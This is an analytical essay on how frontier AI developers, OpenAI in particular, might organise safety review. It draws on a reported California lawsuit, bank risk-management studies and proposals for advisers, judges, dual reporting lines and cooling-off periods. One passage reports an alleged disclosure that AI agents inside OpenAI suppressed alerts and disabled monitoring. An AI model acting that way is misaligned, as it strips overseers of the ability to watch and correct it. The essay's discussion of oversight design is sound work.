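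David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, thinks the company moves too quickly from one launch to the next. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that Robinson wants AI companies to copy power plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection prevent one mistake from causing a disaster. This supports some separation between reviewers and product teams, because a second review adds little protection if its reviewers have the same boss, use the same data and make the same mistakes as the first.

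### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

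Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

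These are allegations, and they don't settle whether safety staff should be separate. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's models had been misbehaving for months before anyone noticed, so the July reorganisation, which came after the trouble began, can't have caused it. If Bonta is right about the culture, that could support either side, because integrated reviewers might have spotted the weak test environment sooner, while separate ones might have been freer to insist on repairs. The case could be more informative if the court makes public who warned whom about the test environment and what happened to the warnings.

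### Two studies of risk managers in banks

Nobody appears to have compared separate and integrated safety teams across AI companies. There are too few AI companies for a convincing comparison, but there is more data on banks.

Tobias Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015) examined about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. If an application looked risky enough on measurable facts about the borrower, both the loan officer and a risk manager had to approve it. The bank used a sharp cut-off, so Berg could compare similar applications just above and below it. The cut-off also moved during the period, so he could compare loans affected by the change with loans that weren't. Involving a risk manager reduced the default rate by more than 50%.

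This is strong evidence that a second approver can improve decisions. If 4% of loans near the cut-off would default with only a loan officer's approval, fewer than 2% would default if a risk manager also approved them. But Berg compared loans that had a second approver with loans that didn't, so the study can't show whether a risk manager who sat in the sales team and answered to its head would have done as well as one outside it.

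For AI, the result best supports requiring someone else's consent before a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, whereas the bank's risk managers could refuse a mortgage. Mortgages are also easier to review. A bank sees thousands of them and soon learns which ones go bad, and refusing one costs it little. An AI company has perhaps a few major models a year. Delaying one may disrupt its whole business, and it may never find out whether the delay prevented anything.

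Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) addresses status more directly. They built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies, using factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and lower tail risk (smaller losses on the worst days) during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

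Causation is harder to establish in this study than in Berg's. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans for other reasons, so the officer may explain only part of the lower risk. Tail risk in this study also means losses to shareholders, but an AI disaster could mostly harm people who own no shares in the company.

The index also mixes a risk officer's standing with separation from management. A chief risk officer who is one of the best-paid executives is part of management, and hears about plans early for that reason. So the study supports giving the head of safety high rank and an attentive board committee, but it doesn't show that the head should be outside management. For OpenAI, this is a reason to ask how Jain's pay and rank compare with those of the people who run research, as well as whom Jain reports to.

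### Mixed designs

A company could place advisers inside the product unit and leave the final verdict to a separate team. With twelve reviewers, for example, four might work with the engineers from the start of training while the other eight judge the finished model. The advisers would hear about problems early, and the final verdict would come from people with no past advice to defend.

This works only if the four advisers pass information to the eight judges. The advisers should keep dated notes on every serious concern and on what the product unit did about it, and the judges should be able to read them without asking the unit's permission. The judges should also rerun some tests themselves. The product unit must not treat an adviser's encouragement as approval. Otherwise, an engineer can say in October that "safety signed this off in March", and the judges' separate verdict will look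 like a broken promise.

The IMF panel proposed a lighter version for its evaluators. García-Silva and colleagues suggested that evaluators and staff discuss the findings informally before the evaluators draft their recommendations. Staff could then correct errors and help work out what is practical, which might make them more willing to carry out the recommendations. But staff could also use the talks to bargain over the findings. Putting the findings in writing before the first meeting would let the board see what changed.

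Another design gives the head of safety two reporting lines. Glaese could continue to direct the daily work of OpenAI's safety teams, while the head of those teams also reported to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Internal auditors often have a similar arrangement, but the two lines are seldom equal. If Glaese decides the head's pay and the committee only receives a quarterly presentation, the head will know that Glaese's opinion matters more. The committee would need to approve the head's pay and have the same powers that a board has over its head of internal audit. The head would also need the right to bring disagreements to the committee before a release.

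Two reporting lines require fewer people than two teams, so they suit a small company that can't spare eight people to judge what four others have advised on. But they protect the head of review better than the staff, because a junior reviewer whose manager wants a launch to go through without objections still reports only to that manager.

If people rotated between advising and judging, judges would know how training works and advisers would know what a final review looks for. A cooling-off period would stop people from judging work they had recently helped with.

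A one-year cooling-off period would leave a team of twelve short of judges. If major models appear about every 110 days, roughly three come out in that year. With four new advisers for each model, all twelve reviewers would have advised on a model within the year, and nobody would be left to judge. If the same four people advise for a whole year and then spend a year cooling off, the team at any time would have four advisers, four people barred from judging and four judges. The barred reviewers could still build tests or train new staff, but four judges are not many for a frontier model. A frontier AI developer can easily afford to hire four more people, which would bring the number of judges back to eight.
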